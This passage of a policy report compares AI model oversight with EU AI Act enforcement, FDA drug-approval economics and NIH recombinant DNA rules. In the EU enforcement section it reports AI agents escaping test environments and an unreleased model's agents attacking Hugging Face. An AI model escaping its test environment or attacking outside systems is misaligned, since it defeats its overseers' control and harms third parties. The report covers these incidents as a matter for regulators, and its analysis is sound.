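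The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Do European rules delay AI products?

Companies and politicians often blame European regulation when an AI product reaches Europe late. Several well-known products did arrive late, but for different reasons.

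| Product | First or wide launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Delay in days | Main documented cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 | Data protection, for part of the delay |
| Meta AI, an assistant | 18 April 2024 | 20 March 2025 | 336 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 | Competition law, by Apple's account |
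| OpenAI's video generator Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 | Company choice |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 56 | Company choice and US opposition |

The AI Act is not the main documented cause in any of these cases. Its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after the first four products had reached Europe. They did apply when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, but Anthropic chose who received the model and the White House opposed giving it to more organisations. The dates alone do not rule out the possibility that companies held products back because they expected the Act to cause trouble.

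Data protection law has the clearest record of causing delay. Google left the EU out when it opened Bard to about 180 countries in May 2023. Ireland's regulator objected to a planned EU launch in June because Google had not given it enough information, and Google launched there in July after giving users more information and more control over their data. The objection therefore explains only the last month or so of the delay. Britain had almost the same data protection law and got Bard on the first day, so how a company and its regulator apply a law can matter as much as the law's wording.

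The Irish regulator also asked Meta in June 2024 not to train its models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta then postponed the European launch of its assistant. The version it launched in March 2025 could do less than the American one.

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology companies open their products to rivals. Apple's own behaviour partly supports this explanation. Apple Intelligence worked on Macs in the EU from October 2024, and the competition law's strictest rules covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. However, the software supported only English at first, so many Europeans would have had to wait for their own language anyway. Sora's delay is evidence against blaming EU law, because Britain and Switzerland are outside the EU and had to wait just as long.

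These cases cannot show how common delays are, because they leave out products that launched in Europe without delay. A better test would compare launch dates in the EU with those in similar countries outside it, before and after the Act's duties began.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky did use a comparison group to study a related question. After Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, they compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries, more than 8,000 in all. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools that get around internet blocks.

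A larger study by the same economists a year later, with over 36,000 programmers, had different results. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The effect of losing the product therefore depended on the user, and quoting the first result alone would be misleading. Neither study measures the effect of a late launch, because people who have never had a tool have not arranged their work around it. Because the ban was based on data protection law, the studies also provide no evidence about the AI Act.

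### The Commission's powers over models

The Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

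The office used the mildest of these powers first. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the formal requests for information that the office sent model developers on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored those models after release.

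On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later step, though some news reports called the questions an investigation. By early December, requests for information were the only enforcement measures against model developers that the Commission had made public.

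Under the Code's existing reporting deadlines, the Commission should have received much of this information. A signatory must report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five days of learning of it, a death within ten days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, so a report under the Code would have been due no later than 26 July. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but did not say how promptly.

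It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market, and an unreleased model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. That reading would let the Commission respond to an escape but not inspect the test environment beforehand. The Code's signatories also promise to manage risks during development, so a court may have to decide how much of that promise the Commission can enforce.

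The AI Office may not have enough people to check what developers tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Developers don't need the office's approval to release a model, so a staff shortage will not delay releases the way it would at an American agency with licensing power. But it does make mistakes in developers' reports more likely to go unnoticed. In November, three campaign groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their tests and computing power. They also asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

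## Drug approval: the measured costs of slow and fast review

Reviews of AI models are too new, and mostly too secret, for anyone to measure how often they go wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decided since 1938 which new drugs Americans can buy, and researchers have estimated the harm done by both its delays and its mistaken approvals.

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that officials were considering a process for releasing future AI models once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed four weeks later, left review voluntary. Only Congress could make binding rules, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

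### How drug approval works

A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals before testing it on people. In the decisive trials, some patients receive the drug and others receive a placebo or an existing treatment. These trials often take years and involve several thousand people. The company then sends the results to the FDA, which decides whether the company may sell the drug for a stated use. Faster FDA review can therefore shorten only the last part of the wait before approval. After approval, the company and the FDA continue to watch for side effects.

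Congress changed this procedure in 1962 and again in 1992.

| | Before 1962 | After 1962 | After 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | The drug is safe | The drug is safe and works | The drug is safe and works |
| Time limit for the FDA | 180 days | None | A target, by 2008 ten months for most drugs and six for urgent ones |
| If the FDA takes longer | The company may sell the drug | The company waits | The company waits |

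Before 1962, a drug could be sold if reviewers did not finish in time. The 30-day deadline in the American AI Security Act would similarly allow a model to be released.

The severe birth defects that thalidomide caused in Europe prompted Congress to pass the 1962 law, although the FDA had kept the drug off the US market under the old rules. Some American doctors had received thalidomide for experiments, which the government barely supervised, and the new law tightened control of such experiments. But the requirement to prove that a drug works addressed a different problem, that companies were selling expensive drugs of doubtful value.

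The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made drug companies pay for reviews in return for faster decisions. By 2008 their fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent each year on reviewing new drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The law combined a deadline with money for more reviewers, whereas Executive Order 14409 set a 30-day limit without new money.

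### Fewer new drugs after 1962

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether patients had gained from the 1962 law. He counted new drugs based on a chemical that no company had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 of these a year between 1951 and 1962 and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970, a fall of 61%.

The law might not have been the cause, because the number had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress acted. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a simple model to the years 1948 to 1962:

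n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X reflects recent prescription sales, P reflects recent spending on doctors, and N is the number of drugs already introduced. Companies want more drugs to sell when the market is growing, and each year they close a share k of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. Peltzman estimated k at about two-thirds. Given sales and spending after 1962, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than the actual number, so he attributed the whole decline to the law.

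A comparison with Britain also suggests that the law greatly reduced the number of new drugs. American companies introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 from 1966 to 1971. If American introductions would otherwise have changed in proportion to Britain's, the law cut them by 54%, compared with 66% in Peltzman's model for the same years. Britain is an imperfect comparison because many of its companies also sold in the United States and may have dropped drugs they could not afford to test for the FDA.

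The drop in new drugs could still have been good for patients if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman tried to test this by looking at what doctors prescribed. If companies had been exaggerating their claims before 1962, demand for new drugs would have fallen as doctors learned from experience. After 1962, when the FDA checked the claims first, demand should have held up better. He compared the two periods and concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases. This estimate leaves out safety, which he covered in a longer study.

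Peltzman's estimate rests on a weak assumption, that doctors find out whether a drug works by using it. Many patients recover without treatment, which is why trials need a comparison group. After 1962 the FDA re-examined the drugs it had approved for safety alone and eventually judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years. The forecast is also fragile, because Peltzman fitted four numbers to only 15 years of data and then projected eight years ahead. An essay published by the Cato Institute describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policy experts gave early studies like this one. The fall in new drugs was probably real and largely due to the law, but the size of the loss to patients is much less certain.

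Counting drugs that never appeared also leaves out the harm from drugs that came late. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay prompted by Hassett's remark, cites propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The essay says experts estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Such estimates depend on how quickly American doctors would have started prescribing the drug.

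### What faster review gained and lost

The 1992 law allowed economists to study the effects of faster review. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) developed a method for weighing speed against safety. They estimated how much earlier drugs reached the market because of the law, and used sales to estimate the value of the extra time. To estimate the losses, they looked at drugs submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

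The working-paper version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), estimates that faster review gained 180,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most about 56,000. The loss figure is an extreme upper limit because it assumes that the law caused every withdrawal and that no patient benefited from the withdrawn drugs. On these figures, the gain was at least three times the loss.

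However, the estimates of the loss and the gain measure different things. The economists based the loss on deaths and illness, but they estimated the gain in money and then converted it into years of life. In a later summary, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion, which matches the life-years if each is worth $100,000. If each is worth $300,000, the same money equals only 60,000 to 103,000 life-years. The lower figure is barely above the upper limit for the loss, and the higher is less than twice that limit. The money also includes drug companies' profits, which matter to the economy but do not prolong anyone's life.

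The estimate of harm may be far too low as well. One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller that caused heart attacks. The economists attributed 1,349 deaths to Vioxx, based on a database of side effects that patients, doctors and companies had chosen to report. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues instead compared the medical records of people who took Vioxx with those of people who took other painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of these were fatal and each person who died lost 16.2 years of life, the loss from Vioxx alone was about 630,000 to 1 million years. Even the lower figure is twice the highest estimate of the total years of life gained from faster review.

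An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths as the product of a mathematical model. A more serious objection is that faster review may not have caused those deaths. A large trial linked Vioxx to heart attacks in 2000, but regulators did not remove the drug, and it stayed on sale until its maker withdrew it in 2004. A few more months of review in 1999 might therefore have changed nothing. Better monitoring after approval would probably have saved more people than a longer review.

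Vioxx also shows how much one widely used product can affect the total. A review body could handle hundreds of cases well and still do more harm than good because of one mistake. An average over a few years can therefore make a fast system look safe because its worst mistake has not happened yet.

Fast approval can bring equally large gains. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the wider economy. During the pandemic, everyone could see the harm caused by delay, which is rarely true of an ordinary drug.

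### Decisions made just before a deadline

A deadline may change how reviewers decide as well as when. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that the FDA's approvals bunched in the weeks before its deadlines. They then compared the later safety of those drugs with that of drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest label warning.

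Carpenter's team first reported problems with 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter admitted that his team had omitted four or five warnings, though he said the FDA's records were also missing many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005: 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

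These percentages correspond to only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few corrections could change them substantially. If three of the 13 were wrongly counted and three more of the other drugs deserved a warning, the rates would be 11% and 6%, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

Better records would not solve another problem with the comparison. Reviewers may take longer over drugs that worry them, so the risky ones would be approved near the deadline even if nobody rushed. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, corrected errors in the data of a follow-up study that Carpenter published with other colleagues in 2012. After also allowing for other differences between the drugs, it found no statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in this result, but the objection about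 worrying drugs is sound regardless.

The studies therefore give good evidence that deadlines affect when decisions are made, but weak evidence that they make decisions worse. The pressure to decide by the deadline could be greater under the American AI Security Act. An FDA reviewer who needs another month can miss the target and keep the drug off the market, but the NSA would lose its power to hold back a model once the deadline passed.

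### How much proof a disease calls for

Reviewers also have to decide how much evidence is enough. In a typical drug trial, a drug that does not work has a 2.5% chance of passing, and the trial is large enough to give a drug that does work an 80% chance. Both numbers are conventions that statisticians brought to medicine from other industries, especially manufacturing.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, base a drug trial's acceptable error rates on the harm each error would do to patients. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, while rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease, which matters more when the disease is worse. They estimate the harm from each error using data on how much illness and death each disease causes, then find the trial size and approval threshold with the lowest expected harm.

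A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a trial produces a score that averages 0 for a useless drug and m for a good one, with a standard deviation of 1, and that half of all candidate drugs are good. Let c be the cost of approving a useless drug divided by the cost of rejecting a good one. The best pass mark is the score at which a good drug is exactly c times as likely as a useless one to produce that result, which gives

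pass mark = m/2 + ln(c)/m.

With m = 2.8, a pass mark of 1.96 gives the usual 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug and 80% chance of approving a good one. The best pass mark is 0.58 for a deadly disease, where rejecting a good drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one (c = 0.1), and 2.22 for a mild disease, where the reverse is true (c = 10). The table shows the results of 1,000 trials, counting the less serious mistake as 1 and the more serious one as 10.

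| Disease and pass mark | Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly, usual | 2.5% | 12.5 | 100 | 1,013 |
| Deadly, best | 28% | 140.8 | 6.6 | 207 |
| Mild, usual | 2.5% | 12.5 | 100 | 225 |
| Mild, best | 1.3% | 6.6 | 140.8 | 207 |

The usual pass mark is almost right for the mild disease but causes nearly five times as much harm as necessary for the deadly one. It would be the best choice only if approving a useless drug were about 4.8 times as bad as rejecting a good one. This weighting may reflect the blame reviewers face, since people who die without a rejected drug are rarely noticed. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard".

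The full calculation, which also varies the size of the trial, gives similar results. In the working-paper version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) estimate that regulators should accept a 27.9% chance of approving an ineffective drug for pancreatic cancer, 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Their estimate for prostate cancer, which is less deadly, is 1.2%, about half the usual rate. A regulator that applies the usual rate to every disease can therefore be too strict for some patients and too lenient for others.

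These results depend on how many candidate drugs work. If only one in ten did, the pass mark for the deadly disease in the example would let through about 250 useless drugs and 99 good ones. The best pass mark would then let through about 9% of useless drugs instead of 28%. A low standard could also give companies less reason to run good trials, an effect the calculation does not include.

The FDA has four programmes for serious diseases that speed up reviews or accept earlier signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour instead of longer survival. But Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the published descriptions that these programmes use a different pass mark. The FDA has since published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers knew beforehand. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes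 the guidance's treatment of prior knowledge as information instead of personal belief. Using that information is separate from adjusting the pass mark for the severity of the disease.

An AI reviewer faces the same choice. A model that might help someone break into a power plant should need stronger evidence of safety than one that might produce more spam. If officials hold every model to the standard needed for the first, they will block many useful models like the second.

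### The first product of its kind

Review can also be slow because a product is of a type reviewers have not seen before. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Dora Stern (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of a new type spent 34% longer in FDA review than later ones of the same type, an extra 7.2 months. That works out to about 28 months for the first device and 21 months for later ones.

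Difficult technology explains little of the gap. Stern found that review times were largely unrelated to how new the technology was, but became much shorter after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. The first company apparently waited while the FDA worked out what to ask for. Small firms were also less likely to be first, perhaps because they were less able to afford the delay.

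This result is relevant to the secret framework under Executive Order 14409. Each frontier model may have an ability that reviewers have not tested before, so its developer could be in the position of a first entrant every time. If the reviewers published what evidence they want, a developer could prepare it during training.

### Approving updates in advance

AI has also created a problem for the FDA's usual way of approving medical devices. A company that significantly changes an approved device normally has to apply again. That is manageable for a hip implant but not for software that its maker could improve every few weeks.

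In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan when it first reviews a medical device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can release an update that follows it without another application, as long as the device keeps its original medical purpose. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

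For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans could get advance approval to retrain it on images from new kinds of scanner. The company could release a new version under that approval only if it found at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and did no worse than the old version for any age group. The company would need a new application for the software to look for tumours too, because that is a different purpose.

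The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices with AI by January 2025, but only a small minority had one of these plans. Many of the devices were older than the guidance. Writing a plan also takes extra work and requires a company to know in advance what it will want to change.

Such plans could shorten the queues that would form if every update to a frontier model needed review. In the earlier example of five developers, the office could complete four reviews a month but received 6.25 requests when every update needed one. If approved plans covered 80% of the updates, it would receive 2.25 requests a month, and the average wait would be about 10 days. The office would need some of the time saved to examine the plans and check that developers follow them.

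The EU's Code of Practice already lets developers do less for a new model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one, but developers make that comparison themselves. Under a change control plan, the regulator would agree to the tests and limits beforehand. The plan could not cover dangers nobody had thought to test for, so developers would still have to report unexpected abilities.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

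Several critics of Hassett's idea think the FDA is the wrong template. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, for example, argues that it fits badly because AI models are not drugs. The most important difference is that a drug has a defined use. A company asks to sell it for a particular disease, and a trial can enrol people who have that disease. A general-purpose model has no single use, so it has no trial population. The same model may write a school's timetable and look for faults in a bank's software, and testing it on one task reveals little about the other.

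A drug trial measures harm to the people who take the drug, but the worst misuse of a model harms other people. Suppose that one user in a million is able and willing to carry out a serious attack. A trial with 3,000 randomly chosen users would have only a 0.3% chance of including one, so the model would almost certainly appear safe. Reviewers therefore have to imitate attackers instead of watching ordinary users. Such trials would be more useful for measuring harms to users themselves, such as bad medical advice or emotional dependence, because ordinary users would experience them.

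Drugs also differ from AI models in how long they stay in use. People may take a drug for decades, so ten months of review is a small part of its useful life. A frontier model can have a successor within about four months, so if each had to wait ten months for review, the public would always be at least two versions behind. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support approval before release but acknowledge that administrative procedure may be too slow for the pace of AI. They want to copy the FDA's involvement at several stages of development, which could catch dangers earlier and leave less work for the end.

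The reviewer's interests also differ. The FDA has no competitive use for the drugs it tests, but the NSA, which sets the threshold under Executive Order 14409, also conducts cyber operations. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* argues that a model sent first to the NSA for classified testing has become part of one country's intelligence apparatus rather than passed a safety review. That is too strong as a general claim, because the same tests can identify dangers to the public. But an agency that benefits from a model's ability to attack may prefer to keep a flaw secret even when fixing it would make the public safer.

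Outsiders could study the FDA's mistakes because they knew which drugs it had approved and when, and which ones later received warnings. The US government keeps most of its AI reviews secret, so outsiders can't check them in the same way.

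## Recombinant DNA research: loosening a strict review by risk class

In 1976 the US government issued strict rules for federally funded research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genes from different species. Within five years it had exempted most of this research. The committee that oversaw the rules then began reviewing human gene therapy trials, and continued for more than two decades after another agency had become mainly responsible for them.

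### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974, two years after the first report of the recombinant DNA technique, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria a drug resistance that their species did not already have, and the second as joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. Berg's group feared that altered bacteria might escape and infect people, but nobody knew how likely this was.

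Seven months later, 155 people, 21 of them from the press, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) recounts that the participants voted by show of hands, and that an overwhelming majority wanted most of the research to go ahead with precautions. The published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), recommended matching the precautions to the estimated risk, starting strictly and revising the rules as scientists learned more. For the time being, it advised against a few experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins.

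The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to write detailed rules. The committee first met the day after the conference, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after Berg's letter. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

### Four kinds of laboratory and a weakened bacterium

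Talbot describes the guidelines' four levels of physical containment in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. The examples in the table come from the Asilomar statement, which had four similar levels.

| Level | Main precaution | Example from Asilomar |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practice of a hospital laboratory that grows bacteria from patients | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
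| P2 | Safety cabinets for some steps | Copying DNA from a cold-blooded animal, such as a frog |
| P3 | Air flows into the laboratory, never out | Copying DNA from a warm-blooded animal, which is more likely to contain hidden viruses that infect people |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves | Making a very dangerous human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics |

The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria that survive poorly outside a laboratory. Most scientists used K-12, a harmless strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. For riskier work they had to use weaker versions of K-12, such as ones made sensitive to sunlight, and the committee had to approve the data on how well these survived.

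The risk of an escape depends on both kinds of containment. If bacteria escape from a P2 laboratory in one experiment in 100, and a weakened strain has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving outside, the chance of a surviving escape is one in 100 million. If bacteria escape from a P3 laboratory in only one experiment in 10,000, but the strain survives one time in 100, the chance is one in a million. With these invented numbers, the simpler laboratory is 100 times safer because of the strain it uses. The Asilomar statement accordingly allowed for less physical containment as the strains improved.

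### Exempting most of the research by 1981

By 1978 NIH had found its own rules unnecessarily restrictive, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). The main evidence came from a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where experts agreed that the *E. coli* strain K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks.

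NIH took 18 months after the workshop to issue the first revision, partly because it published two drafts for comment and held public meetings. But the revision included a procedure for making later changes faster. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public and voted. NIH then made the final decision. It revised the guidelines 13 times between April 1979 and August 1982, about once every three months.

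| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for experiments in general, and exemptions for those with the least potential hazard |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 experiments, many of which scientists now had to report only to a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with more kinds of host cell |
| July 1981 | Exemption of research with K-12 and a few other hosts |

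About 80% of all studies used K-12, so the July 1981 decision exempted roughly that share. By the mid-1980s, nearly 90% of experiments were exempt, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*.

The local committees helped bring this about. Every institution doing the research had to have a biosafety committee, which from 1978 included at least two people from outside the institution. These committees could handle routine cases without sending them to Washington. Their representatives also wrote the letter that led NIH to exempt K-12, so the people who handled low-risk cases could tell NIH that reviewing them was pointless.

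Some scientists wanted to go further, and in April 1981 the committee discussed a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. One of its two sponsors was David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar conference. After almost a year of debate, the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and to require advance review of certain experiments. By then these requirements affected only a small part of the research, so keeping them was much less of a burden than it would have been in 1976.

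### Whether the strict rules were worth it

By 1983, nobody had found any harm from the research, and Talbot wrote that year that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of copies of recombinant DNA. Alexander Rich, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), estimated the number of experiments at between 100,000 and a million. If one experiment in 33,000 caused visible harm, 100,000 experiments would have a 95% chance of producing at least one case. The absence of known harm is therefore good evidence that ordinary experiments were safe, but weaker evidence about the most dangerous ones, because scientists had avoided those or done them under strict containment.

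The burden on researchers is less clear, and neither Johnson nor Talbot quantifies it. Scientists postponed some experiments, and many had to use special laboratories and file paperwork for work that turned out to be harmless. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, also called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT. A board of local residents with no prior knowledge of the subject heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the work resume with a few extra restrictions.

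The rules don't seem to have delayed the first major product much. Eli Lilly won approval for human insulin four years after scientists first made it in engineered bacteria, while the National Academies put the usual time for approving a new drug at six to eight years. But one successful product cannot show how the rules affected the rest of the field.

Rich reported that many scientists came to see Asilomar as an overreaction. In hindsight, the restrictions on K-12 were unnecessary, but in 1975 the scientists could not rule out that an organism would escape and multiply, and most of the research continued while they gathered evidence. The 1976 rules are harder to defend, because they were stricter than the experts at Asilomar had thought necessary.

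### A new task for the committee

By 1982 the committee was running out of work. A presidential commission suggested in its report, *Splicing Life*, that the committee might review plans to transfer genes into people, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. The committee agreed, and in 1985 a subcommittee drafted more than 100 questions for researchers to answer. In 1988 the committee approved its first such trial, in which scientists used genes only to mark cells.

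In the early 1980s few other bodies were prepared to judge gene therapy, but this soon changed, as the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014) explains. The FDA claimed authority over it in the mid-1980s and built up a specialist staff. Each trial also needed approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee at every institution involved, so four kinds of reviewer were checking the safety of the same trial.

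As applications increased in the early 1990s, the committee struggled to keep up. In 1995, NIH and the FDA agreed that the FDA would take primary responsibility and NIH would publicly review only novel trials. In July 1996, NIH proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approval to the FDA (National Institutes of Health, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). After public opposition, NIH kept the committee but took away its power to approve trials.

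Researchers still had to submit every trial to the federal committee if they had NIH funding or worked at an institution that received NIH money for recombinant DNA research. The committee's advice was not binding, but it could still delay a trial, because by 2013 a biosafety committee could not give final approval until the federal committee had finished its review.

### The defence after Jesse Gelsinger's death

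In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found that the researchers had conflicts of interest, had changed the trial without approval and had failed to report harmful effects properly. The consent documents also left out information. After this, it was hard to argue for less oversight. In 2000 NIH moved the committee's public reviews ahead of the local reviews so that local boards could use its advice.

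The committee's supporters could point out that it was the only one of the four reviewers required to meet in public, and that it compared harmful effects across trials, which a university's own board could not easily do. A study of 53 of its public reviews, from December 2000 to June 2004, found that members often raised safety problems. Their most common concern about a trial's design was the choice of patients, especially the need to exclude those at greater risk.

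These suggestions probably made some trials safer, but the study did not record how serious each problem was or compare gene therapy with other experimental treatments. Most importantly, it did not report how many dangers the committee found that the FDA and the local boards would have missed. Gelsinger's death is also weak evidence for reviewing every trial in advance, because several of the failures happened during the trial, when better monitoring would have helped more than another review of the plan.

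### The overlap and the end of case-by-case review

By then the committee was publicly reviewing a smaller share of trials, down from all of them in 1992 to 37% in 2002 and 20% in 2012. For the other 80%, the extra burden was mostly paperwork. The committee told researchers within 15 days whether it had chosen their trial for public review, and the FDA had 30 days for its own decision, so a researcher who applied to both on the same day lost little time. The chosen trials had to wait for one of the committee's four meetings a year. If applications arrived at random, the average wait would be about six and a half weeks, more than two weeks longer than the FDA's limit.

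At NIH's request, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, examined whether the individual reviews were still necessary. In December 2013 it concluded that most of them were no longer of any benefit and might be impeding research, according to Medical Xpress' *New IOM report assesses oversight of clinical gene transfer protocols* (2013). The Scientist notes that researchers testing gene therapies had considered the reviews a burden.

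The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) proposed a public review only if the other bodies could not assess a trial adequately and the trial also met one of three conditions:

- it used a new gene, carrier or delivery method for the first time in people;
- its safety data came from a new and unproven kind of laboratory or animal test;
- it might have toxic effects that were not widely known.

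NIH's director could still choose other trials for public review if they raised serious ethical or social concerns. Under these rules, a planned trial for children with a rare nerve disease would still have had a public review, because both the gene and the way of delivering it were new. A new use for a familiar treatment would not have been enough to qualify a trial for review. The report recommended that NIH's director choose the trials, because a committee that selects its own cases can perpetuate itself.

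NIH adopted much of this in 2016, when it let the local boards decide whether a trial needed the committee's review, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials in 2019, 24 years after giving the FDA primary responsibility.

### Why the laboratory rules loosened faster

Laboratory research and gene therapy differed most in their evidence. Most laboratory work used the same bacterium, E. coli K-12, so one finding about it justified exempting about 80% of studies. Gene-therapy trials used different genes, carriers and groups of patients, so good results in one trial did not show that the next would be safe. A gene-therapy patient had also died. It was therefore reasonable to loosen gene-therapy review somewhat more slowly.

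But uncertainty about gene therapy justified a careful review, not four reviews of the same safety questions. The overlap lasted partly because the committee also gave the public a way to follow the research, and probably also because officials feared blame, especially after Gelsinger's death. NIH could have kept the public meetings and the shared records of harmful effects without asking the committee to screen every trial, which is close to what the Institute of Medicine recommended.

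The laboratory rules were also easier to change because they were never law. Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. If Congress had written the containment levels into law, NIH could not have revised them every three months. However, flexible rules do not guarantee change, because the gene-therapy review was part of the same guidelines.

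### How far the comparison with AI goes

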